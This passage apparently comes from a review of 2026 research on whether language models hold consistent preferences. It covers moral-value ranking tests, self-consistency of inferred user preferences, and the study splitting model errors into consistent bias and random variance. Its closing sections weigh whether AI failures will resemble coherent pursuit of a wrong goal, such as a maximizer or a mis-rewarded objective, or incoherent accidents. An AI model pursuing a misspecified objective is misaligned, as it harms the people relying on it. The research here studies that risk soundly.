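In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test. They gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. They used six levels of severity and presented each set of pairs in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the models, so sampling noise can't explain the results.

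In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer for every pair. If each of the 21 comparisons between principles were decided at random, only about one set in 400 would fit a single ranking. But the model followed the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets.

A mixture of rankings fitted only 13 sets. A set can fail this test even when a single ranking passes the looser one. Suppose a model judges A worse than B 90% of the time, and B worse than C 90% of the time. If it picks a ranking at random each time, at least 80% of its rankings must put A worse than B and B worse than C, so it should judge A worse than C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, its majority judgements still fit the order A, B, C from worst to best, but no mixture of rankings fits. Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture predicts better than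 one noisy ranking, which it can do without fitting exactly.

Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, physical harm went from the worst of the seven moral violations to the second least bad in Grok's ranking. Choices that depend on order in this way do not fit a utility function in the as-if sense unless the order of the stories counts as part of the outcome, and a utility function that included the order would be of little use for predicting moral choices.

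Averaging a model's answers can correct for a simple habit of choosing the first option, but it can also hide inconsistent rankings. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all severities and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have one consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those four, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set of answers. Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers from both orders before fitting their utilities.

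The models answered without reasoning, and Tak and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning first would have made the answers more consistent. Wasson and colleagues also point out that passing the test would not prove that a model weighs moral values, because a process with no moral content could produce a consistent ranking.

An agent that acts for a person needs to estimate that person's utilities. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If a model answers $300 for one flight and $400 for another, it should also say that the person would be indifferent between them when the second costs $100 more. The models' answers to these two kinds of question often disagreed, and averaging over repeated answers did not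 remove the disagreement. So a model's estimates of someone else's preferences may not fit one utility function in dollars. The study did not measure the models' own preferences.

### Consistent and random errors

An agent with the wrong goal should make mistakes that point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of language models by splitting their errors into two parts:

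error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the random part, as when it chooses a different answer each time. The researchers call the random part's share of the total "error-incoherence". It can rise even as a model becomes less random:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
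| Large | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 62% |

In this invented example, the larger model is better on both measures, but most of its remaining errors are random.

Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models that included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks covered science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that was random. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

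The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, a smaller share of the larger models' errors was random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed the same or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, so they knew both the goal and the right way to pursue it. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The networks seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

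These experiments are closest to the fixed-goal sense, because they test whether a system's failures consistently serve some other aim. They don't test the axioms. Some of the noise the researchers set out to measure came from the prompts, because they varied the worked examples shown to the model before the science questions. Random errors also don't rule out a maximizer, since an agent that cared only about paperclips would be indifferent between the answers to a chemistry quiz and might answer differently each time.

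Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that systems which optimize one fixed quantity are a vanishingly small fraction of possible systems of the relevant kind. This rarity is weak evidence about trained systems, because training doesn't pick from the possibilities at random. Systems that do arithmetic correctly are also a vanishingly small fraction, but training can produce them.

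The inference also depends on the training objective being right. Hägele and colleagues believe it was close to right in their tasks, where the correct answers were known, but they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, because a more capable model will pursue the wrong objective more reliably. Random errors can also shrink without any change to the model. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An agent usually can't do this with actions in the world, because it may be unable to undo and repeat them.
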